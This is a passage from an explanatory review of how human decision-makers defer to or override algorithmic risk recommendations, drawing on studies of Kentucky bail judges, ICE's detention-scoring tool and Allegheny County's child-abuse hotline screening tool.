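| Detain | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |

Without a recommendation, a judge would detain a defendant whose risk they put at 22% and release one whose risk they put at 15%. The judge would instead release the first defendant if the recommendation were to release, and detain the second if it were to detain.

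The example follows Albright's version of the theory, simplified so that strict bail always leads to detention. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, used in the caseworker example, counts detention as a mistake only when the person would have behaved well. With the same penalties, it gives a starting threshold of about 17%, and about 11% under a detain recommendation. In their model, a release recommendation raises the penalty for needless detention, while in Albright's it lowers the penalty for a bad release. Albright's version seems more realistic for bail, since a judge is unlikely to get into trouble for a needless detention that nobody can identify. Both versions predict the same direction of change.

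McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might hesitate to go against a recommendation. The first is institutional, because an override may bring an audit or a public backlash. The second is psychological. People tend to feel losses more sharply than equal gains, and they measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation becomes that reference point, a mistake made by overriding it will hurt more, even if nobody else notices. An organisation could reduce the first concern by promising not to punish reasonable overrides, but that promise would do less to address the second.

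Whether the shift improves decisions depends on how well the judge was already weighing the harm from each kind of mistake. In the main version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge and the algorithm's designer agree on how harmful each mistake is, so an extra penalty for disagreeing with the recommendation can only make decisions worse. But suppose a bad release does society 4 units of harm, and a judge worried about headlines treats it as 5. The release recommendation in the table would then bring the judge's threshold to where society would want it. Kentucky's legislature evidently believed its judges were too strict. Albright measured how bail decisions changed but not how defendants behaved afterwards, so the study cannot show whether the legislature was right.

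McLaughlin and Spiess also use the model to show that if people are afraid to go against cautious advice, the algorithm should give that advice less often, and that it can help to make no recommendation in uncertain cases. People can then use their own information freely, because there is no penalty for going against advice. Kentucky's law similarly made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, although the reason was not uncertainty in the score. Recommending detention would have made every release in that group harder to defend. Without a recommendation, judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as they had before.

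### Following the machine before an election

If judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, they should follow cautious ones more closely when the public is paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The paper's online appendix describes 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017.

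A visible mistake has worse consequences for a judge shortly before an election, as in the bottom row of the table above. This explains the timing better than information does, because an algorithm does not become more accurate for a few months before an election and then less accurate again.

However, judges may have become tougher before the election and would then have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia, cite earlier research showing that judges tend to give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. A judge who wants to look tough will agree more often with any advice to detain. The election study therefore fits the blame theory but does not separate deference from a general fear of voters. Its sample of 17 judges is also small.

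Its other finding, that rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, counts against the idea that public scrutiny makes people use algorithms more wisely. In the laboratory studies of automation bias, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. Voters hold judges to account for something narrower than accuracy. They see the released defendants who commit crimes but never see the detained ones who would not have, which gives judges more reason to be cautious than to be accurate.

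### When following the algorithm would be better

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes the strongest empirical case in this field for deferring to an algorithm. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants.

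Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and they went against it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. But they did not ignore it, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may accept its ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer of them, which is a disagreement about policy. Or the judge may think the algorithm has ranked this person wrongly, which is a disagreement about prediction. To isolate skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) there would have been if the court had released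 the 80 with the lowest scores. Because both groups are the same size, any difference in misconduct comes from who was released.

Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, but Angelova and colleagues were able to estimate it. The city's judges worked in rotating shifts, and chance largely determined who heard which case. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released more than 95% of them. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everybody. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at every level of leniency.

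An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7%. If that is right, the defendants whom judges detained were on average safer to release than those they let out.

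The result depends on the extrapolation. If one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. But Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious extrapolation, which extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the few remaining defendants. This put the share at 87% or more. Because judges may care more about serious crimes than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which gave almost the same answer, 91%.

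The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and this was not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict their results in the second. These judges overrode no less often than the others, and in similar kinds of cases. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not set them apart either. Police work was the only background that made a clear difference, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more skilled judges.

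The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm did not have. Each judge received a report with details such as where the defendant lived and whether an officer had noted a threat to a victim. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk, and too little to officers' warnings. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug problems and whether the person could afford bail, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

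This complicates Lange's advice that people should avoid deferring when they know something the system probably did not consider. Nearly every judge in the city knew something like that about nearly every defendant, and most judges would have done better to disregard it. Extra information is a good reason to override the system only if the person can tell which parts of it matter, and people sometimes misjudge whether they can.

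An organisation that wanted to let only skilled people override the algorithm would find it hard to identify them. Even with several years of data and outcomes that courts record, most of the study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to tell reliably who improves on the algorithm. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would reduce misconduct on average in this city, but it would also lose the decisions of the judges who improve on it.

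The comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it supports trusting the algorithm's ranking of defendants but does not show that the line between "release" and "detain" is in the right place. A court could adopt the ranking and still argue about how many people to hold. An approval rule that makes judges follow the recommendation settles both questions, even though the evidence bears only on the ranking.

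The algorithm may also be unusually good, or the judges unusually poor. The review *Man and machine* describes a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that many American counties use. In that study, the algorithm's recommendations led to more mistakes than judges made on their own, because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily. Whether deference improves decisions therefore has to be checked for each tool and each court.

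### A large effect and frequent overrides

Stevenson and Doleac studied the same Kentucky law as Albright and found that it had little effect. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its starting level. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation in roughly two out of three cases. Some judges followed it more than 70% of the time, while others almost never did.

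The four-point rise and the 50% increase in lenient decisions differ because the two studies measured different things. Albright counted first bail decisions that required no money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people who actually left jail. Many defendants who receive money bail pay it, and in Kentucky a judge could also reconsider the terms if someone had not paid after 24 hours. Before the law, judges were lenient in about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases, yet 63% of such defendants got out. The samples are not identical, but the gap is wide enough to show that many people were leaving jail despite an initial demand for money. When judges stopped asking such people for money, Albright's measure rose and the release rate did not. The change still mattered to defendants who kept their savings, but it did much less to reduce the number of people in jail.

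The high override rate is also consistent with Albright's finding. An increase of 15 points from 31% brings lenient decisions to about 46%, so the recommendation changed many decisions even though judges still rejected it more often than not. Finding out whether a rule causes deference requires measuring how much the recommendation changes decisions, as Albright did. Most organisations only have the override rate, which measures how often final decisions differ from the recommendation.

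The fading effect is harder to interpret. Judges may have returned to old habits, or the recommendation may have given them less protection from blame as the law drew less attention. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, which makes later years hard to compare with earlier ones. Albright's data stop then, so the 30 to 40% estimate covers only the first two years under the law.

Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a score to identify low-risk, non-violent offenders for alternatives to prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders who received such an alternative went from 34% to 33%. The median judge followed the recommendation for about 40% of the people it covered.

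*Man and machine*, the 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, similarly finds across the wider literature that algorithmic tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. It gives particular weight to the first randomised field trial of a risk score in a court (sample of 1,891). Judges who received the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but made errors at about the same rates as judges who did not. An older analysis of 22 pooled studies did find that risk tools were associated with less incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

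The review goes too far when it says that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias among judges. Frequent overrides do not rule out over-reliance, because a judge can reject good advice in some cases and accept bad advice in others. The randomised trial shows that the score did not make decisions more or less accurate overall, but some decisions may have improved while others got worse, as happened when Beck and colleagues made it more work to reject an AI's figures. The review also does not cite Albright's study, which most directly isolates the effect of a recommendation.

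It is right, however, about the limits of a recommendation by itself. Judges who have strong views, secure authority and an easy way to reject a recommendation often reject it. Most staff in a welfare office or an insurance company have less freedom, so judges' override rates are probably a poor guide to what these staff would do under the same rule.

A recommendation to release also offers a judge more protection when the people who control the judge's career agree with it. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky, where judges must win elections, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints them and two governors in a row had championed reform. A Kentucky judge could blame the legislature for a release that went wrong and still lose the next election. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score as part of a wider overhaul of bail, but so much else changed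 at once that the score may have contributed little to the fall.

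## US immigration detention: what happened when the option to recommend release was removed

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport and decides whether to detain them during their cases. Its officers consider whether a person will disappear and whether they are dangerous, much as a bail judge does, but they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence. Since 2013 they have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a scoring program that recommends whether to detain each person. In June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the program could make. Officers could still release people, but the share they released fell by about half.

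### How the tool works

The tool is a weighted points system, not modern AI. It combines database records with answers from an interview, according to Koulish and Evans in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (2020). The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious mental illness. The tool then checks whether the law requires detention, for example because of certain convictions or an existing deportation order. If so, it recommends detention regardless of risk.

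For everyone else, two ratings of low, medium or high matter most. One is for danger to the public and draws mainly on criminal records. The other is for flight risk and originally drew on things like family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer. Fixed rules turn each pair of ratings into a recommendation. At launch there were four possibilities:

- detain without bond
- detain, but allow release on bond (a payment of at least $1,500)
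- release
- leave the decision to a supervisor

The officer must agree or disagree with the recommendation and give reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then reviews the case and makes the final decision. A lawyer for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) told The Intercept that ICE does not show detainees their ratings or the recommendation, and that they cannot appeal within the agency. They can ask an immigration judge for release, but may wait weeks or months in jail for a hearing.

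### Officers disagreed, and the tool moved towards them

The Obama administration hoped the tool would steer officers towards detaining fewer people. It expected resistance, so it let officers and supervisors record objections. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, used those objections to study dissent in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. ICE used 19 versions of the tool during that period.

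The researchers compared how often officers objected to the tool's low-risk and high-risk ratings. An officer who objects to a low rating usually wants tougher treatment, and one who objects to a high rating usually wants milder treatment. Because the two groups of cases also differ in other ways, they used a statistical method to separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of officers' different tolerance for each rating. They call that difference in tolerance "punitive bias".

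Officers objected more to low ratings than to high ones, so their dissent mostly pushed towards detention. They also objected more to low ratings for danger than for flight risk. Fear of blame could explain this, since a released person who commits a crime is likely to cause an officer more trouble than one who disappears.

The records do not show what each person would have done if released, so some of these objections may have been right. But officers' knowledge of individual cases is a weaker explanation for when they objected. In the year after the 2012 election, officers' dissent from one version of the tool fell from 30% to a little over 15%, although that version had not changed. Before the 2016 election, dissent from another unchanged version rose from about 4% to almost 14%. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump during that campaign, and Koulish and Calvo found that the endorsement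 had a measurable effect on officers' punitive bias in the following days.

According to Koulish and Calvo, policymakers responded to dissent by adding, deleting and reweighting the tool's risk factors to reduce objections. Koulish and Evans write that ICE could change the points for each factor, the seriousness of each offence, the cut-offs between ratings, and the recommendation attached to each pair of ratings. By 2015, for example, the tool recommended detention without bond for anyone rated medium on both scales. ICE also changed the flight score over time so that community ties counted for little and facts such as the date of entry counted for more.

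Overall dissent fell from its very high early level, partly because of these edits, which managers made to suit the people using the machine. Deference, the usual suspicion when agreement rises, therefore doesn't explain all of the change.

### New York before and after the changes

Hausman, a political scientist who had worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office for a lawsuit against the agency. According to *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), the tool last recommended bond on 13 February 2015 and last recommended release on 5 June 2017. The table covers people the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight.

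| Year | Low-risk cases | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | ICE released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 | 0 | 85 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 215 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 30 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 47 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 36 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 5 |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 62 | 3 |

In 2013, the New York office was more lenient than the tool, so its staff were willing to reject recommendations to detain, but by early 2017 they were rejecting recommendations to release. Hausman's totals imply that between January and 5 June 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people, but the office released or offered bond to only 32. Most of the fall in release for this group therefore came before the tool lost the option to recommend it. Koulish and Evans also conclude that officers began dissenting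 in February 2017 and that the June edit formalized their practice.

After the tool lost the option to recommend release, the office detained 310 of 322 low-risk people without bond. The tool recommended detention for only about 15% of the 322 and left nearly all the others to a supervisor without a recommendation. A supervisor who released someone could no longer point to a recommendation if the release went wrong.

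The 2015 change is harder to interpret. Across all risk levels, the New York office detained 60% of people without bond in 2014 and 92% in 2015. But the government had announced new enforcement priorities in November 2014, and the office's caseload halved, so it was probably arresting a different mix of people.

### Measuring the effect of the June 2017 update

To separate the effect of the software update from the wider turn towards detention, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made shortly before and after 5 June 2017, a method called regression discontinuity in time. Gradual influences, such as officers' response to a new president, should be almost the same on either side of that date, so a sudden jump in detention suggests that something specific changed that day.

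Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of all decisions to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers followed those recommendations almost as often as before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who rejected the tool's advice and ordered release, so the small increase in dissent among officers had less effect than it would have if their decisions had been final.

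Before the update, officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. ICE staff seem to have treated a recommendation to release as permission and a recommendation to detain as almost an order. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, by contrast, often rejected recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that the ICE staff's lack of independence may explain the difference.

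This asymmetry can make agreement rates misleading. Suppose the old tool recommends release for 100 people, and staff release 40 of them. If the new version recommends detention for the same 100 people, and the same staff release three, the agreement rate rises from 40% to 97%.

When ICE removed the release option, it also made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often and changed the flight-risk scores. In the New York lawsuit, the plaintiffs said the new version classed longstanding residents as high risk, according to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. An officer who saw "high" where the old version would have shown "low" might have believed that the person was more likely to flee, and responded to that prediction rather than to the missing recommendation. Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed, so the halving of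 releases is best read as the effect of the whole update. Albright's Kentucky study is better evidence about recommendations alone, because the scoring formula there stayed the same.

The method also cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect of any instruction that managers gave staff at the same time. Officers may have read the missing option as an order from their managers and obeyed it without trusting the software. Even so, the study gives strong evidence that ICE could change who stayed in detention by updating its software, and that staff with the formal power to resist mostly did not use that power.

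### A policy in the software and an officer's name on the decision

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said it had removed the release recommendation to align the tool with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to a statement in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release". An ICE spokesman said that staff could override the tool and that it could still recommend bond, Daily Dot reported from a Reuters story. The New York records contradict the claim about bond, at least for that office, because the tool recommended bond in none of the 11,185 cases after 13 February 2015.

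The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued in February 2020, alleging that the agency's New York office had an unannounced policy of refusing release to almost everyone. William Joyce, the office's deputy director, denied this under oath. He said that staff considered each person individually, that most of those arrested had convictions or pending charges, and that people across the country were increasingly missing hearings after release. Government lawyers added that the tool was leaving more decisions to supervisors and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often.

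None of this persuaded the judge, Alvin Hellerstein. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, he noted that the office had released around 40% of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, on bond or otherwise, but only 1 to 2% in 2018 and 2019. ICE did not claim that the people it arrested had suddenly become more dangerous in 2017, and the evidence showed that it was arresting more people with no criminal record. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. ICE had not argued that such a policy would be lawful.

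Whether the officers or the agency had made the decision mattered legally. Courts can review an agency-wide policy, but federal law prevents them from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgement about whether to release a particular person. An immigration judge within the government can reconsider that judgement. Laws usually require human review as a safeguard, but ICE used it as a defence. By insisting that a human had decided each case, ICE was also arguing that there was no policy for the court to strike down.

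Removing the option to recommend release also made the real reasons for detention hard to find. A manager could say that the officer had decided, and an officer could say that the tool had recommended detention or no longer recommended release. The detained person received a basic form saying that ICE had decided to detain them. Talbert's example of eCAT, the disability examiners' software, raises a similar problem. Hausman argues that agencies should make policy changes like this as openly as any other.

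### The court orders changed little

In spring 2020, Hellerstein ordered the New York office not to apply stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017. This was a weak baseline, because the office had already detained 94% of people without bond in 2016. The plaintiffs soon returned to court and said ICE was still using the altered tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, train its officers, have them document each assessment, and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The agency disputed the allegations and said it had never had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

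Newsday reported that the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4% between the settlement and February 2025. Both rates were lower than the release rate of just under 2% that had led to the lawsuit. In mid-2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* explains that the order required ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs and extended the monitoring period.

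Joe Biden was president for nearly all of that period, so the practice outlasted the administration that removed the release option. The settlement was meant to restore individual judgement through training and paperwork, but neither gave officers much reason to think their superiors wanted different decisions. An officer can fill in a form about an individual assessment without seriously considering release.

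### The tool in 2025 and 2026

Homeland Security still had the Risk Classification Assessment at the end of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*. It is much less clear how officers have used it since. Migrant Insider's *The Detention State* reports that a large release of ICE records in June 2025 included data from the tool only up to September 2023, with more than 330,000 records from the preceding fiscal year.

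Meanwhile, ICE has tried to remove much of the discretion that the tool was supposed to guide. A memo of 8 July 2025 told staff that people who had entered the country without inspection had to be detained, even if ICE arrested them years later. Staff could release them only through a narrow procedure called parole. By January 2026, more than 300 judges had ruled against this policy in over 1,600 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*. Those judges had a written policy to examine, whereas the plaintiffs in New York had first needed years of data to show that a policy existed.

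The federal appeals court covering New York has also rejected the mandatory detention policy, while two other appeals courts have accepted it, as *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* (2026) reports. Villagran wrote in September that the Supreme Court may soon settle the matter (*ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026). If the policy survives, far fewer people will be eligible for the discretionary release decisions that the tool was built to inform.

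## Child-abuse hotline screening in Pennsylvania: a default that supervisors can override

ICE staff almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. At the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff rejected the tool's cautious recommendation, to investigate a family, about four times in ten over two years. In both workplaces a frontline employee recommended a decision and a supervisor made it, so the formal procedure does not explain the difference. Because of a software fault, Allegheny staff also saw thousands of wrong scores, which provides a rare test of whether they can recognise one.

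### How the tool works

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate allegations of abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate reports of neglect and similar concerns. These discretionary reports made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool, which the county has used since August 2016, covers only these reports.

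The tool is a statistical model, not a language model. Its developers first fitted it to nearly 77,000 past reports. It estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years, using the family's county records, such as earlier hotline reports, jail and court records, public benefits and behavioural health treatment. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and a household gets the score of its highest-risk child.

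A call screener speaks to the caller, searches the records and enters the details before generating the score. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. In a 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described two situations in which the software fills in a default:

- Under the high-risk protocol, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 sets the decision to "investigate".
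- Under the low-risk protocol, a score of 1 to 12 in a household where every child is at least seven sets it to "do not investigate".

In both situations the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the number, and the supervisor can override the default. For other reports, the screener sees the number and there is no default. The caseworkers who later visit the family never see the score, so researchers can use the caseworkers' findings as a separate check on the hotline's decisions.

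The first version had only the high-risk default, and it combined the prediction of removal with a prediction that someone would report the family again. A second version replaced it in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Most of what researchers know about staff disagreement comes from the first version.

### How often staff disagreed

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 61% of the reports the tool marked for automatic investigation. Researchers who used different dates and excluded different reports found similar rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues found 66% up to December 2017, and Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found 63% from December 2016 to July 2018. The county's 2024 review cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults. For more recent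 years, the county wrote that supervisors override both protocols "regularly" but gave no rate.

Even the 61% overstates how much staff deferred. Before the tool existed, they were already investigating 58% of the reports it would have marked, so they would probably have investigated most of these families anyway.

The other 39% were not necessarily cases of under-reliance, because the score estimates the chance of a removal within two years, while staff have to decide whether today's call justifies a visit. They may believe the score but still decide against a visit because a colleague investigated the same family last month.

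Fear of blame should have made staff more likely to accept this default, since a child may die after a decision not to investigate. But the county had limited capacity. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. Visiting one marked family therefore took time that staff could have spent on another, which gave them a practical reason to question advice to investigate.

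### The fault that showed staff wrong scores

From its launch until February 2019, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, often entering a zero where a family did have a record. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could still see the correct information in the original records.

Researchers later recalculated the scores. In a longer analysis in 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the recalculated scores with those shown on screen for 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The two scores differed in about 78% of reports, usually by a small amount. Some differences arose because staff had updated the case details, not because of the fault. The table shows what happened to the flag that marked a report for automatic investigation.

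| | Staff saw a flag | Staff saw no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for one | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault created a natural experiment. In their first paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Caseworkers who visited the families then offered services in more than half of the investigations in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. These caseworkers had not seen any score, so their decisions are good evidence that the hotline staff had noticed real danger.

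Staff were less successful when the displayed score was too high. Across most of the score range, they investigated these reports about as often as correctly scored ones. They resisted more only at the top of the range, where they investigated 57% of the reports flagged in error, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

The 2022 analysis compared reports that had a false flag with unflagged reports that had similar true scores, controlling for the type of allegation and the screener who took the call. The false flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, which would turn a 50% chance into 71%. Investigations that followed a false flag also seemed less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias where screening a report out needed a supervisor's approval. The evidence is thin because it rests on the 41 reports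 in the table. The p-value for the effect on investigations was 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set.

The two results are compatible. Staff rejected false flags more often than true ones, but false flags probably still caused some investigations that would not otherwise have happened.

False flags cannot explain why staff disagreed so often, though, because only 41 of the 932 flags (about 4%) were false. Even if staff had overridden all 41, most of their overrides would still have been of flags that a properly working tool would also have raised.

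The missing flags are harder to interpret. More than two-thirds of the reports that should have had a flag did not get one, yet staff investigated them as often as the reports that did. The default may have had no effect, or the families whose flags were missing may have been in more obvious danger, since the fault did not affect reports at random.

After the tool arrived, the share of these highest-risk reports that staff investigated rose from 65% to 77%, even though most of them had no flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, some of the apparent obedience to the default was a response to the information in the score.

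### Why disagreement survived

Staff had information about each case that the tool lacked, because they heard the caller's account and could ask questions, while the tool used administrative records. Screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm that evaluated the launch, that a report took 25 to 35 minutes on average. In interviews described in the county's review, Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was causing a family's problems, then decided how much weight to give the score. Because the score arrived only after screeners had gathered this information, they could form a view first, as participants do in the standard laboratory experiment.

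Among flagged reports, Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear link between how high the score was and whether staff chose to investigate, after accounting for the other facts of the case. Staff seem to have taken the flag as a reason to consider an investigation and then decided on other grounds.

Newer screeners followed the score only slightly more closely than experienced ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that staff caught errors because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 screeners who had worked at the hotline before and after the launch with 16 who had started since. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points among newer staff and 0.8 among experienced staff, which adds up to about 21 and 15 percentage points across the whole scale.

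But newer staff were just as good at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score understated the risk of an unflagged report, experienced staff were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was right, and newer staff were 15 points more likely. This counts against the worry that people who learn a job alongside a machine never develop their own judgement. But the evidence covers less than two years, and the newer staff worked with experienced colleagues who could teach them.

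Doubts about the score probably helped too. Eighteen screeners answered a 2017 survey for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). Half were confident the tool could assess risk accurately, and 72% thought a score occasionally seemed wrong. Their main complaint was that the tool could not take account of a family's circumstances, such as help it was already receiving.

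They were right to be suspicious, because the fault was distorting scores at the time. The county also later removed the prediction of further hotline reports from the score, because a high value could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The fault lasted two and a half years. Staff could protect individual families by overriding the tool, but the software kept producing wrong scores for other families. Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt the county discounted their feedback.

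The override procedure made disagreement fairly easy. A supervisor already had to rule on every discretionary report, so a screener who disagreed with a flag did not need to start a separate appeal. The supervisors had also made these decisions themselves before the tool arrived. ICE supervisors used the same kind of authority to overrule officers who wanted to release people, which suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval protects dissent only if the supervisor is open to it.

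Some of the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed still felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. None of these studies varied the procedure, the information or the training separately, so they cannot show which mattered most.

### Closer to the score, but not clearly better

The tool brought decisions closer to its own measure of risk. Before the county introduced it, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and declined to investigate one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's review. Afterwards, they investigated fewer of the lowest-risk reports and more of the highest-risk ones.

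It is less certain that this protected more children. The 2019 evaluation compared about 31,000 children before the launch with 34,000 after it. After the launch, a larger share of the investigated children turned out to need help, and the number of investigations did not rise substantially. But children whom staff did not investigate were no less likely to be reported again within two months. Among those aged four to six, new reports rose slightly, though the tool may not have been the cause because the county had stopped automatic home visits for this age group at the same time. The evaluators also found no sign that screeners had become more consistent, but they had only enough data to detect a very large change.

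A second evaluation, of a later version of the tool, had different results. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) found that the investigation rate rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of reports under the high-risk protocol. The share of investigations that led to services fell by 8 percentage points. That share also fell for abuse allegations, where the tool plays no part, so something else probably caused at least some of the drop. The researchers could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic.

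Researchers also disagree about how the tool affects racial gaps. The county's review relies heavily on a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the tool cut the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists two of that study's three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, as members of the team that built the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who were not on that team, also found that racial differences generally narrowed, although some longer-term differences widened.

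In their 2022 analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change. Their analysis covered the tool's first 17 months and included reports of every risk level, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen them strictly by the displayed score.

| Share of reports investigated | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
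|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child in the report | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child in the report | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Child in a poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| No child in a poorer neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

When staff used the tool, the racial gap was 9 points, the same as before, whereas the tool alone would have produced a gap of 15. The gap between neighbourhoods was 1 point with staff and would have been 11 without them. Correct scores might have made the racial gap even wider, because Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault tended to make scores too low for Black children and too high for white children. A gap does not by itself prove unfair treatment, since the need for help may differ between groups. But these figures suggest that a rule forcing staff to follow the score would have widened both gaps, even if the tool helped to narrow the racial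 gap when staff could disagree.

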